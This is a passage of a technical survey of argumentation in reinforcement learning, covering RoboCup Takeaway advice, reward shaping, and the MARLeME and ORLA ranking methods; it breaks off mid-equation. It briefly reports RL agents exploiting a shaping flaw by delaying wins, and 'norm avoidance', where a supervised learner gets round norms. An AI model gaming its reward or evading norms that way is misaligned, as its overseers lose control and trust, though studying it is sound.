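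The agent also has to tolerate inconsistent answers. Suppose again that a attacks b, and that the agent assumes reversal. If the person accepts only b one day and only a the next, the first answer implies that b ranks above a and the second implies that it doesn't, so no order fits both. Participants in the kidney study gave different answers to identical cases. Zaninotto and colleagues propose allowing a limited number of labels to be wrong. This would let the agent keep an order despite a mistaken answer, but the agent might also treat a real change of mind as an error.

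Finally, the agent needs a graph of which arguments attack which. Zaninotto and colleagues imagine that the user provides it, but people often disagree about the attacks, as in the vaccination dialogues. *A Bayesian Approach to Direct and Inverse Abstract Argumentation Problems* (2019) treats such disagreement as uncertainty about the graph. If 90 of 100 people see an attack between two arguments and 10 do not, the method gives each of several possible graphs a probability. Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues ask instead whether people's different graphs could come from one shared set of factual attacks, combined with each person's own preferences.

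The graph can also be inferred from people's judgements, but several graphs may fit the same judgements. It helps to know which arguments people reject as well as which they accept. Zaninotto and colleagues cite a result by Mumford and colleagues that finding defeats to match a complete labelling takes polynomial time if all three labels (accepted, rejected and undecided) are known, but is NP-complete if only the accepted arguments are known.

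An agent can infer a preference that people don't hold if its graph is missing an argument. In the insulin case, the students may have rejected the argument from poverty because of an objection that the original graph left out, such as Carla's own need for the insulin. An agent that used this graph and assumed reversal would instead conclude from their most common choice that they rank the argument for replacing the insulin above the argument from poverty.

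## An expert's ranking of values guides robot soccer players

An agent doesn't need to infer a ranking if its designers supply one along with the graph. Yang Gao and Francesca Toni, at Imperial College London, took this approach between 2012 and 2015 in a method called *argumentation accelerated reinforcement learning*. The designers write down rules of thumb for a task and rank the values behind them. While the agent learns, a program works out which rules to follow in the current situation, and the agent earns a small extra reward for following them.

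*Argumentation-Based Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway* (Gao, Toni and Craven, 2012) presented an early version for a single soccer player learning to keep the ball. In 2014, Gao and Toni turned to teams whose members all learn at once. In a team, rules that make sense for each player separately can send two players after the same opponent.

### The game and its arguments

In N-Takeaway, a simulated game from the RoboCup robot soccer project, N takers try to win the ball from N + 1 keepers on a small field. The keepers follow a hand-coded strategy, and each taker learns separately. An episode ends when a taker gets the ball or the ball leaves the field. Each taker receives a reward of 10 when the episode ends and −1 for every other learning step, so takers do best by ending episodes quickly.

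K1 is the keeper with the ball, K2 is the next closest keeper to it, and so on. A taker can tackle (run straight at the ball) or mark a free keeper (block the path between that keeper and the ball). Two takers facing three keepers have 3 × 3 = 9 joint choices, and three takers facing four keepers have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. This number grows exponentially with team size, which is one reason teams learn slowly.

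Gao and Toni wrote five kinds of argument, each of the form "do this action if this condition holds". Each kind promotes its own value, and they ranked the values from their knowledge of the game:

| Rank | Argument | Action | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tackle | tackle the ball | this taker is closest to K1 | stop the keepers holding the ball |
| 2 | Angle | mark a keeper | seen from K1, this taker has the smallest angle to that keeper | intercept passes quickly |
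| 2 | Closeness | mark a keeper | this taker is closest to that keeper | tackle quickly after a pass |
| 3 | Open | mark a keeper | seen from K1, every taker is at least 15 degrees from that keeper | prevent passes to open keepers |
| 4 | Far | mark a keeper | every taker is at least 10 units from that keeper | prevent passes to distant keepers |

Only arguments whose conditions are true at that moment enter the graph. Two arguments attack each other exactly when they recommend different actions to the same taker or the same action to different takers. In *Argumentation-Based Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Takeaway*, a shorter paper from the same year, Gao and Toni call these internal and external conflicts, respectively. Internal conflicts arise because a player can do only one thing at a time. External conflicts rest on the tactical assumption that one taker can tackle or mark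 a keeper alone and a second would be wasted.

Since every attack is mutual, the designers do not have to choose among the four rules for combining preferences with attacks.

### From five arguments to a plan

Gao and Toni work through a situation with two takers, T1 and T2. T1 is closest to the ball and, seen from K1, has the smallest angle to both free keepers. T1 is also closest to K2, while T2 is closest to K3. Neither keeper is open or far. Five arguments therefore apply:

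- T1 should tackle (tackle).
- T1 should mark K2 (angle).
- T1 should mark K2 (closeness).
- T1 should mark K3 (angle).
- T2 should mark K3 (closeness).

Six pairs of arguments attack each other. The argument for T1 to tackle conflicts with all three arguments for T1 to mark someone. The argument for T1 to mark K3 also conflicts with both arguments for T1 to mark K2 and with the argument for T2 to mark K3.

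Without the ranking, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The three preferred extensions correspond to three plans. In one, T1 tackles and T2 marks K3. In another, T1 marks K2 and T2 marks K3. In the last, T1 marks K3 and T2 gets no advice.

The ranking puts tackling first, so the arguments for T1 to mark a keeper can no longer defeat the argument for T1 to tackle. The other three conflicts are between values of equal rank and stay mutual. The grounded extension now follows in two steps:

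1. Nothing defeats the argument for T1 to tackle, so it is in, and the three arguments it defeats are out.
2. The only argument that defeated "T2 should mark K3" was "T1 should mark K3", which is now out. "T2 should mark K3" is therefore in.

The advice is for T1 to tackle and T2 to mark K3. T2's advice depends on T1's only because of the conflict over K3, and no rule required T2 to wait for T1's decision.

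### What the theorems guarantee

Gao and Toni prove that the advice never assigns two different actions to one taker or the same action to two takers. Both results follow from the attack rule and hold for any ranking, good or bad. If the grounded extension broke either condition, it would contain two arguments that attack each other, and no ranking can make such a pair acceptable together.

Gao and Toni take a third theorem, on the quality of advice, to mean that any advice a taker receives promotes the highest value among all the arguments that apply to that taker. In their proof, they suppose that the extension contains only a lower-valued argument for some taker. The taker's higher-valued argument would then defeat it. They conclude that the extension could not defend itself, but a teammate's argument can provide the defence.

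Suppose there are three takers and T1 tackles. K2 is open and K4 is far, and T3's only arguments are for marking those two. T2 has the smallest angle to K2 and no angle or closeness argument for any other keeper. T2's angle argument for marking K2 defeats T3's lower-ranked open argument for doing the same. T3's argument for marking K4 is then unopposed, so T3 receives that advice even though it promotes the lowest-ranked value. The advice is sensible because T2 already has K2 covered. A taker may therefore get the best task its teammates have left, which is a weaker guarantee than the theorem's.

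None of the theorems guarantees that every agent gets advice. With this ranking, the closest taker always gets advice because its argument for tackling outranks every argument that conflicts with it. Barring an exact tie for closest, the grounded extension in Takeaway is therefore never empty. Other takers can get no advice because angle and closeness rank equally. In the example from Gao and Toni's shorter paper, T2 is closest to both K2 and K3 and has the smallest angle to K2. The paper gives "mark K2" as the advice, but this requires angle to rank above closeness. Under the paper's stated equal ranking, the arguments for K2 and K3 defeat each other and T2 gets no advice.

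To compute the advice, the takers need to know one another's applicable arguments, which they can learn by observing their teammates' positions or exchanging short messages. They do not need to compare joint actions. N takers have N(4N + 1) possible arguments, which is 18 for two takers and 39 for three. Two takers have only nine joint actions, so joint actions outnumber arguments only in larger teams. Five takers, for example, have 105 possible arguments and 7,776 joint actions.

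### Turning advice into rewards

Gao and Toni use the advice for *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards during training to speed up learning. They object to methods that restrict what agents can do, such as forcing the takers to follow the advice, because learning cannot then correct a mistake in the designer's knowledge.

Careless bonuses can teach the wrong behaviour. If a robot gets a point each time it enters a good position, it can step in and out of that position for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

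F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. When we add up these extra rewards along a trajectory, with discounting, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last, after T steps. If the last state has potential zero, every policy that starts from s₀ loses the same amount, Φ(s₀). The best policy with the extra rewards is then also the best policy without them. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between states can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

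The soccer advice is about actions, so Gao and Toni use *look-back advice*, an extension by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each state and action together have a potential Φ(s, a), and at step t the agent receives an extra

Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ.

In Takeaway, the potential is 2 if the grounded extension contains an argument for the action, and 0 otherwise. The printed formula does not specify which taker the argument must be for, so it would also reward T2 for tackling in the example. The method makes sense only if each taker's potential depends on the arguments for that taker.

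If we ignore discounting, a taker gets +2 when it starts following the advice, nothing extra while it continues, and −2 when it stops, so it cannot accumulate bonuses by switching back and forth. The advice still affects early learning because the bonus arrives at once, before the taker's estimates include the later deduction. As the estimates improve, they take in the deduction, and the taker's preference for the advised action should fade.

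When the grounded extension is empty, every potential is 0. The agent goes back to learning from the ordinary reward once any earlier bonus has been deducted. The same happens to a single taker without advice. Gao and Toni regard an empty extension as a sign that the designers need to add knowledge.

### The test

Gao and Toni tested games with two and three takers on a 40-by-40 field, averaging 30 independent runs of each. Takers chose a new action every half second. One group learned with SARSA(λ), which extends the method of correcting estimates from the first section so that each correction also applies to recent earlier actions. A second group used the same method with the argument-based rewards. A third group of hand-coded takers did not learn, but followed the advice when they had any and otherwise tackled.

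Over 40 hours of learning, takers with advice won the ball sooner than those using SARSA(λ) alone, in both games and throughout training. Their results also varied less between runs, and they did much better than the hand-coded takers. Gao and Toni show the episode durations only in charts, with error bars of one standard deviation, and give no significance test. The charts' scales run from 9 to 16 seconds for two takers and from 6 to 13 seconds for three, so the differences are at most a few seconds per episode.

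Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko had already tried to guide takers with reward shaping in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway* (2011). They used three heuristics: spread out, let one taker tackle while the others mark, and a combination of the two. On a 50-by-50 field, all three shortened the time that teams of two and three takers needed to reach a stable way of playing. But Gao and Toni point to results in the longer version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, where the heuristics helped teams of three takers and misled teams of two on a 40-by-40 field. They think the effects were mixed because nobody had a systematic way to produce the heuristics, and they report a larger improvement over SARSA(λ) with their own method.

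This comparison is indirect because Gao and Toni did not rerun the earlier heuristics. They also used a newer version of the simulator and gave their takers extra information about their own distances and angles. The heuristics contain less knowledge of the game than the arguments do. "One taker tackles" fixes the tackler in advance, whereas the tackle argument picks whoever is closest at the time. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better rules rather than from the method used to combine them.

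The paper does not measure what argumentation adds, because it has no comparison group of takers given the same five rules without it, for example by rewarding every action that any applicable rule recommends. A priority list with a rule for ties could also produce the same advice. Because all attacks are mutual and the values fall into levels, one can find the grounded extension by going down the ranking one level at a time. At each level, one accepts every argument that doesn't conflict with a surviving argument at that level or above, then crosses out every argument that conflicts with an accepted one. The argumentation framework makes it easier to prove that the list coordinates the team, and it lets designers add a rule without working out by hand how it interacts with the others.

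Gao (2014) reported in a student talk, *How to Coach Robots to Play Soccer*, that when keepers and takers both used the method, they settled into a way of playing sooner but finished with similar performance. Gao's doctoral thesis, *Argumentation accelerated reinforcement learning*, awarded in 2015, extended the method to a learner that divides a task into subtasks. The thesis reports faster learning in several domains and describes the method as easy to use for people with little background in argumentation or reinforcement learning.

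### Whether learning corrects bad advice

The learning takers beat the hand-coded ones although both used the same arguments and ranking, and Gao and Toni conclude that the method is robust to errors in the designers' knowledge. But the hand-coded takers also had the weakness of tackling whenever they had no advice, so two takers could chase the ball together. The paper does not include an experiment that trains takers on a deliberately bad ranking, which would have tested robustness more directly.

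Shaping theory gives some reason for confidence, but the printed algorithm departs from it at the end of each episode. The algorithm cancels each bonus for an advised action on the following step, so a bonus for the last action is never cancelled. The extra rewards in an episode therefore add up to the discounted potential of its last action, which before discounting is 2 if the taker was following advice and 0 if not. An additional step lowers a taker's reward by only 1, so without discounting, a taker could gain by winning the ball one step later with an advised action, however much experience it had. Withholding the bonus from the last action would fix this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the corresponding condition for potentials on states and cites a proof by Marek Grześ that breaking it changes what the agent finally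 learns.

Advice about actions also has weaker support than advice about states. To support look-back advice, Gao and Toni cite experiments in which agents learned well whatever the potentials were. Bahrpeyma holds that advice about actions is sound only if it affects how the agent selects actions and leaves the reward unchanged. Gao and Toni's method changes only the reward.

Even perfect shaping guarantees less when several agents learn at the same time, as the takers do, because the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual goal is then a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that shaping with potentials on states leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. But there may be several equilibria,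 and shaping can affect which one the agents reach.

They demonstrated this with two agents in a short game. The first agent can choose a safe outcome worth 9. Otherwise both agents must pick an action, and they receive 10 if they pick the same one and −10 if they do not. Devlin and Kudenko repeated each version of the experiment 100 times:

- Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate for the 10 in 72% of cases.
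- With potentials that encouraged coordination, they did so in 100%.
- With potentials that encouraged picking different actions, they did so in 0%, and settled for the safe 9.

With the misleading potentials, the agents never learned to pick different actions, because that is not an equilibrium. They did learn to when given an ordinary bonus for the same mistake that was not potential-based. So with several learners, potential-based shaping protects against some effects of bad advice but still allows a permanent loss. Devlin and Kudenko expected their proof to extend to potentials on actions, such as those in Takeaway, but did not prove that it does.

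*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a more recent algorithm, PIES, that treats advice as a bias on the agent's behaviour and gradually reduces it to zero. In experiments, agents still learned the best policy after misleading advice and learned faster after useful advice. Fading the advice would remove the problem with the last action in Takeaway, but it might not help a team that had settled into a poor equilibrium while the advice was strong.

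### Whose preferences the ranking represents

The designers put tackling first because they expect it to win the ball sooner, so the ranking is tactical advice, not a statement of what any user wants. All the takers share the ranking because they are on the same team. The reward sets their goal, and it was the same with and without the advice.

Suppose a coach wants the team to avoid rough tackles and moves tackling to the bottom of the ranking. A taker would then be advised to tackle only if it had no argument for marking a keeper, or if its teammates' arguments had ruled all of those out. But the reward would still depend only on how quickly the episode ends. If shaping worked as intended, a taker would learn to ignore the advice wherever tackling was quicker, so learning would override the coach's preference just as it would override a real error in the ranking. The coach would have to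 change the reward for the preference to last.

The ranking also stayed fixed during training, although later systems learn it from data. Gao and Toni suggested letting experts revise it while the agents learn. Their algorithm could handle this because it stores the last potential, so each deduction would match the bonus the taker had actually received, even if the ranking had changed in between. For potentials on states, Bahrpeyma describes a theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows such changes without altering the best policies, under similar conditions on timing and on how episodes end. Experts could then correct their tactical advice during training, but the takers' goal would still be to win the ball as quickly as possible.

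## Recovering or learning the ranking of arguments

Gao and Toni ranked the values behind their soccer arguments by hand. Two later systems reuse their arguments and attack rules but compute the ranking. *MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) starts from takers that can already play and derives a ranking that reproduces their choices. *ORLA* (Otero, Craandijk and Bex, 2023) searches directly for the ranking that wins the ball soonest. In both systems, the accepted arguments determine each taker's action, whereas Gao and Toni used them only to adjust rewards during learning.

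Both papers test Takeaway with three takers and four keepers, the version with 39 possible arguments.

### Extracting a ranking from a trained agent

A trained agent's policy may consist of thousands of learned numbers that nobody can read as a strategy. *Model extraction* fits a simpler model to the agent's decisions. MARLeME does this for teams of reinforcement learners. The user supplies recorded trajectories, a set of arguments, the attack rules and a default order for the arguments. The algorithm then works as follows:

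1. For each recorded state, find the arguments whose conditions hold.
2. Separate those that recommend the action the agent took from those that recommend something else.
3. For every pair of an agreeing argument A and a disagreeing argument B, add 1 to the weight of an arrow from A to B.
4. After going through all the states, delete every arrow whose weight is below a threshold p. The aim is to leave no cycles.
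5. List the arguments so that every remaining arrow points from an earlier one to a later one, and use the default order wherever the arrows leave a choice.

Suppose a taker has an argument for tackling and one for marking K3 in the same 1,000 states, and it tackles in 600 of them and marks K3 in 400. The two arrows then have weights of 600 and 400. A threshold of 500 deletes the lighter one, so tackling ranks higher. Because the method counts choices, it can handle an agent that does not always make the same one. Zaninotto and colleagues' exact conditions do not allow for this, since one contradictory answer can leave no order that fits all the answers.

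However, the threshold applies to the raw count, not to how consistent the choices were. If two other arguments applied together in only 50 states and the agent sided with the same one every time, a threshold of 500 would also delete the arrow between them. The default order would then determine their ranking, unless other arrows did. Kazhdan and colleagues present the threshold as a way to balance the data against the user's prior knowledge, with a higher threshold giving more weight to the default order.

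### How well the extracted models did

Kazhdan and colleagues first tried the method on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. They divided position and velocity into 20 ranges each and wrote one argument for each combination of ranges and each of the three actions, for a total of 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200. The extracted model's *fidelity*, the proportion of states in which it chose the same action as the original neural network, was 93%.

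Argumentation contributes very little in this test. Each state falls into exactly one of the 400 combinations, so three arguments apply, one for each action. The ranking only has to pick one of the three, so the extracted model is in effect a table with 400 entries. Each entry holds the action the network took most often in that combination, or the default if the recordings contain too few visits to it. Kazhdan and colleagues also report that an episode took 2.96 milliseconds with the extracted model and 55.3 milliseconds with the network. These computing times show that a table is faster to consult than a network, but they don't measure how well the car drove.

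Takeaway is a harder test because several arguments can apply to each taker and the takers' arguments conflict with one another. Otero and colleagues later trained new takers and ran MARLeME on them. The two studies report the following fidelities for the three takers (T1, T2 and T3) and average match lengths over 1,000 matches, where shorter is better:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | Original takers | Extracted takers |
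|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazhdan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 9.55 s | 10.71 s |
| Otero and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 9.14 s | 12.16 s |

Replacing the original takers with extracted ones lengthened matches by 12% in one study and 33% in the other. The extracted strategies also differed. In Kazhdan and colleagues' run, all three takers ranked tackling first. After that, T2 concentrated on marking K3 and T3 on marking K4, which suggested that one taker tackles while the others cover distant keepers. In Otero and colleagues' run, T1 ranked four arguments for marking K4 above tackling, and T3 did the same for K3. The original takers may have learned different strategies, partly because Otero and colleagues started the ball at random positions. The extraction settings may also have differed.

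High fidelity is less impressive if the agent is easy to predict. A taker has only four possible actions, so a model that always predicts the taker's most common action is right at least a quarter of the time, and much more often if the taker specialises, as T1 and T3 seem to have done in the later run. Neither paper reports how well this baseline does, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking contributed to the fidelity scores of 0.99 and 0.97.

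Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that a larger set of arguments would improve the imitation of T2. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, by Farooq and Iqbal (2026), supports the idea that the vocabulary matters. They fitted decision trees to the policies of simulated drones that exchange messages. The trees reached a fidelity of 78.2% with the drones' raw observations and 97.9% with 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. But each tree had about 1,800 branching points, so people would need software to check it, whereas a person can at least read through a list of 39 arguments. Farooq and Iqbal used software to test 18 properties, and the trees satisfied 16, including all five safety requirements.

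### Searching for a ranking that wins

An extracted ranking can draw only on situations that the original agent encountered. Otero Moreira (2022) calls this limit an "exploration boundary" in *Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning Using Abstract Argumentation*, the master's thesis from which ORLA developed. ORLA avoids it by testing rankings in the game itself.

There are 39! (about 2 × 10⁴⁶) ways to rank 39 arguments without ties, too many to try them all. Many of these rankings lead to identical play, because only 327 of the 741 pairs of arguments conflict, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking that do not conflict never changes what the takers do. The number of different strategies is still enormous.

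ORLA treats building a ranking as a reinforcement learning problem of its own:

- The state is a partial ranking, which starts empty.
- An action adds one unused argument to the end of the ranking, so the strongest argument comes first.
- The reward is zero until all 39 arguments are in place. The takers then play a match using the ranking, and the reward is the length of the match in seconds with a minus sign.

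A poor ranking can produce takers that never go for the ball. ORLA therefore stops a match if no keeper has passed for 10 seconds, and adds a 20-second penalty.

A neural network chooses which argument to add to the ranking next. It receives the partial ranking as a table with a row and a column for each argument. An entry is 1 if the row's argument ranks above the column's, and 0 otherwise. With three arguments a, b and c, the partial ranking that contains only b has a 1 in row b under both a and c, because arguments already in the ranking count as stronger than those not yet added. Adding c puts a 1 in row c under a. For Takeaway the table has 39 × 39 = 1,521 entries. The network uses them to compute a probability for each unused argument, and the program draws the next argument at random according to these probabilities. After each batch of matches, training raises the probability of choices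 that led to better-than-usual scores. After training, ORLA takes the most probable argument at every step and returns the resulting ranking. The takers then need only this ranking, not the network.

The reward is noisy. Otero and colleagues' standard errors imply that match lengths vary by 4 or 5 seconds around their average, while the best rankings differ by about a second. One match is therefore weak evidence of how good a ranking is, and the search has to find patterns across many matches.

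The table also grows with the square of the number of arguments. Otero and colleagues suggest applying ORLA to games such as FreeCiv, for which 11 experts wrote 400–800 rules each. A table for 800 rules would have 640,000 entries. The code page for *ORLA* includes a second, smaller example, a version of the grid game Frozen Lake. For any new task, an expert still has to write the arguments and a program that checks which ones apply.

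Otero and colleagues trained two models. One gives each of the 39 arguments its own rank, as in MARLeME, and the other ranks only the five values, as Gao and Toni did. Each value's score is the average rank of its arguments, so all takers share the same priorities.

### Results on three field sizes

Every learned model trained on a 40-by-40 field. The table gives the average length of 1,000 matches in seconds:

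| | 30 × 30 | 40 × 40 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded takers | 8.16 | 13.32 | 14.83 |
| Expert's value ranking | 7.06 | 9.68 | 13.27 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | 7.28 | 9.14 | 14.99 |
| Ranking extracted by MARLeME | 8.02 | 12.16 | 19.96 |
| ORLA, ranking of 39 arguments | 7.13 | 9.23 | 13.71 |
| ORLA, ranking of five values | 7.19 | 8.67 | 13.29 |

On the training field, agents using ORLA's ranking of 39 arguments won the ball about a quarter sooner than agents using the extracted ranking, although both systems could have produced either ranking. This supports searching for a ranking directly when matches take little compute to simulate. The advantage may be smaller elsewhere. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained decision trees directly on the reward and found them competitive with trees that imitate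 a neural network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) also supports direct training.

The ranking of five values did best on the training field. Its scores were 36 for tackling, 25 for angle, 23 for closeness, 14 for open keepers and 12 for far ones. The expert's order was the same except that angle and closeness were equal. Otero and colleagues credit the small change of ranking angle above closeness with shortening matches by about 10%, from 9.68 to 8.67 seconds. They present ORLA as a tool for discovering strategies.

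What it discovered is less clear. Under Gao and Toni's rules, the tie between angle and closeness can leave a taker without advice. Otero and colleagues define defeat differently, so that neither of two equally ranked arguments defeats the other. Taken literally, their definition means that both arguments are accepted and the taker gets two instructions. Either way, the expert's takers lack a single clear instruction. Putting angle first supplies one, but so would putting closeness first, which the paper does not test. The improvement may come from breaking the tie, in whichever direction.

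Researchers could test every ordering of the five values, because there are only 120 without ties and 541 if ties are allowed. They could run many matches with each ordering and see whether ranking angle above closeness beats the reverse.

The gaps between scores are also easy to overinterpret. Defeats depend only on the order of the scores, so scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would produce exactly the same matches. Otero and colleagues nonetheless read the 13 points between tackling and closeness as a strong preference and the two points between angle and closeness as a weak one.

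On the other two fields, the improvement over the expert's ranking disappears, with differences of 0.13 and 0.02 seconds that are both within the margin of error. The ordinary learner took 13% longer than the expert's takers on the largest field. Otero and colleagues attribute ORLA's robustness to its mix of expert knowledge and learning, but the expert's ranking was just as robust without any learning. Much of the robustness probably comes from the arguments. "Closest to the ball" and "smallest angle" mean the same on a field of any size, whereas the ordinary learner used distances and angles whose typical values change with the field. Good arguments are not enough, though, since the extracted ranking used the same ones and did worst on the largest field.

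An ordinary learner might do just as well if it had the same information. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined earlier studies in which readable programs handled new conditions better than neural networks did. In one set of grid tasks, networks that saw the whole grid failed on much larger grids. When the researchers gave a simple network only the few observations the programs had, it scored perfectly on large grids in four of the five tasks. The corresponding test in Takeaway would train an ordinary learner only on which of the 39 arguments apply.

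### A strict ranking works as a priority list

With Gao and Toni's tied values, one can find the grounded extension by going down the ranking level by level. When no two arguments tie, one can simply go through the applicable arguments from strongest to weakest, accepting each one that conflicts with none accepted so far.

This works because every attack is mutual, so an argument's defeaters are exactly the stronger arguments that conflict with it. The procedure labels all of these defeaters before it reaches the argument, and it accepts the argument only if they are all out. The result is a complete labelling, and it is the only one because defeats always run from stronger to weaker arguments and so cannot form a cycle.

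For a single agent, this reduces to following the first rule that applies, because the strongest applicable argument is accepted and conflicts with every argument for a different action. Computer scientists call such a list of rules a *decision list*, which doesn't require a theory of argumentation.

A team's list is more interesting because one taker's advice can rule out another's. Suppose four arguments apply, in this order of strength:

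1. T1 should tackle.
2. T2 should mark K4, because K4 is open.
3. T3 should mark K4, because T3 is closest to K4.
4. T3 should mark K3, because K3 is open.

The procedure accepts the arguments for T1 to tackle and T2 to mark K4. It rejects the argument for T3 to mark K4, because T2 is already doing that, and then accepts the argument for T3 to mark K3. If each taker followed its own strongest rule, T2 and T3 would both run to K4.

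Although the computation is this simple, argumentation is still useful because it separates the conflicts from the ranking. Gao and Toni's guarantee that no two takers get the same task therefore holds for all 39! rankings, so ORLA can try any of them without losing coordination. The conflicts also show why advice was rejected. For example, T3 leaves K4 alone because T2 is already covering it. A designer can also change a conflict without changing the ranking, for example to let two takers mark a dangerous keeper together.

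The shortcut works for one-way attacks under reversal, because the stronger argument then defeats the weaker one in every conflict. It can fail under deletion, which lets someone accept both that a restaurant is expensive and the plan to eat there, whereas following the list would mean rejecting the fact that it is expensive.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity measures whether two models choose the same actions. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how a model reached its choice, which is a stronger requirement. In Otero and colleagues' run of MARLeME, T1's four strongest arguments all supported marking K4. Their reasons were that K4 was open, T1 had the smallest angle, T1 was closest, and K4 was far from everyone. Because these arguments rank highest, T1 marks K4 whenever any of the reasons applies. The ranking matches the original taker's actions 99% of the time,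 but it gives almost no evidence of which reason, if any, resembled what that taker had learned. MARLeME's counting cannot separate the reasons either, since it gives equal credit to every applicable argument that agrees with the action.

Fidelity is also a weak guide to performance. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves a limit on how much return an imitator can lose relative to its teacher. If ε is the proportion of states in which they disagree, weighted by how often the teacher visits each state, the loss is at most

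2Rε / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward for one step and γ the discount factor. No two policies can differ by more than 2R / (1 − γ), so the limit is informative only if ε is below 1 − γ. When γ is 0.99, the two must disagree in fewer than 1% of states, and a fidelity of 0.99 would only just reach that point. The theorem covers a single agent, and a team's mistakes can also affect one another.

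The actual loss depends on which choices differ. Garrido-Merchán weights each disagreement by how much better the teacher's action would have been, which gave a limit about 13,700 times tighter in a typical run of a small key-and-door game. An extracted taker could lose much more from rare disagreements about when to tackle than from frequent ones about which distant keeper to mark. Its mistakes can also lead it into states that the original taker seldom visited, so the recordings contain few examples of them.

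Otero and colleagues call ORLA's explanations totally faithful because they explain the same ranking that the takers use. This is true of a complete explanation of one decision, which lists the arguments that applied, their ranks and which ones were accepted. It may not hold for summaries, such as the paper's description of each taker's strategy by its five strongest arguments. A strong argument that rarely applies has little effect on play, and a teammate's argument can overrule one that applies often.

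The ranking also comes without an explanation. If someone asks why angle comes before closeness, the only answer is that rankings with this feature scored well in the search. Gao and Toni could at least give a tactical reason for putting tackling first. ORLA keeps their descriptions of the values attached to the arguments, such as intercepting passes quickly, but the search never used them.

Neither paper tested whether users understand these explanations. In their survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) find this gap throughout the field. They consider argumentation promising for explaining reinforcement learners, but want much more evidence from realistic systems and user studies.

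Garrido-Merchán's method fits an ordered list of rules to a trained network, then adds, removes or reorders rules whenever this raises the return. In the key-and-door game, the edited list always reached the best possible return, and when the network had only limited training, the list beat it in all 15 runs. But on CartPole, a test of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the method did worse than decision trees in all 15 runs. Each improvement may also make the list behave less like the network, so the final list explains its own decisions faithfully but the network's less accurately.

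### Whether the ranking is anyone's preference

MARLeME's ranking summarises what trained takers tend to do, and ORLA's is used to win the ball quickly. As with Gao and Toni's ranking, human preferences influence both only through the reward.

These rankings can be tested, unlike the ones Bench-Capon had in mind. "Angle matters more than closeness" is a prediction about soccer, and if enough matches showed the opposite, a coach who only wanted to win should change the ranking. An experiment could not refute someone who puts life above property in the insulin case.

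Still, ORLA makes it easier for a person to impose a preference. Gao and Toni's takers would learn to ignore a coach who moved tackling to the bottom, but ORLA's takers follow the ranking directly, so they would comply from the next match. Running the search again would probably put tackling back on top, but the coach could prevent this by barring the tackle arguments until all the others were ranked. The network already excludes ranked arguments, so this would be a small change. Comparing the best restricted ranking with the best unrestricted one would also show how many seconds the takers lose by following the coach's preference.

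Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives people's views a more direct role. In it, advisers use argumentation to supervise a reinforcement learner and judge whether its actions comply with different stakeholders' norms. In an earlier system on which the thesis builds, the stakeholders include the user, the police and the manufacturer. The arguments concern whether a norm applies in the situation, and the agent's success at its task does not determine their strength. The thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts arguments and the relations between them from data, a task that MARLeME and ORLA leave to an expert. This supervision creates a new problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which the agent learns to get round a norm instead of complying with it.

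MARLeME could also work from a person's behaviour, since its algorithm needs only states, actions and a set of arguments. Given recordings of someone controlling a taker, it would produce a ranking that reflects their choices. But a player who rarely tackles may dislike tackling, be bad at it or have been told not to, and the recordings would look the same in all three cases.

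## Argumentative reward learning: extending a few human comparisons to many

Asking people which of two trajectories they prefer avoids some of the ambiguity of recorded play, because people can recognise good behaviour they could not produce themselves. But an agent may need thousands of answers. In *argumentative reward learning*, Ward and colleagues use an argumentation framework to turn 100 or 200 answers into more than 4,000 training labels.

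### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method builds on Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their system, a person watches pairs of short clips of an agent and picks the better one. A neural network called the *reward model* learns to predict a reward for each step, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. If R̂(τ) is the total predicted reward of a trajectory τ, the predicted probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

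Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(R̂(τ₁)) / (exp(R̂(τ₁)) + exp(R̂(τ₂))).

Only the difference between the totals matters. Totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73, and equal totals give 0.5. Training adjusts the network to minimise

loss = −Σ log Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂),

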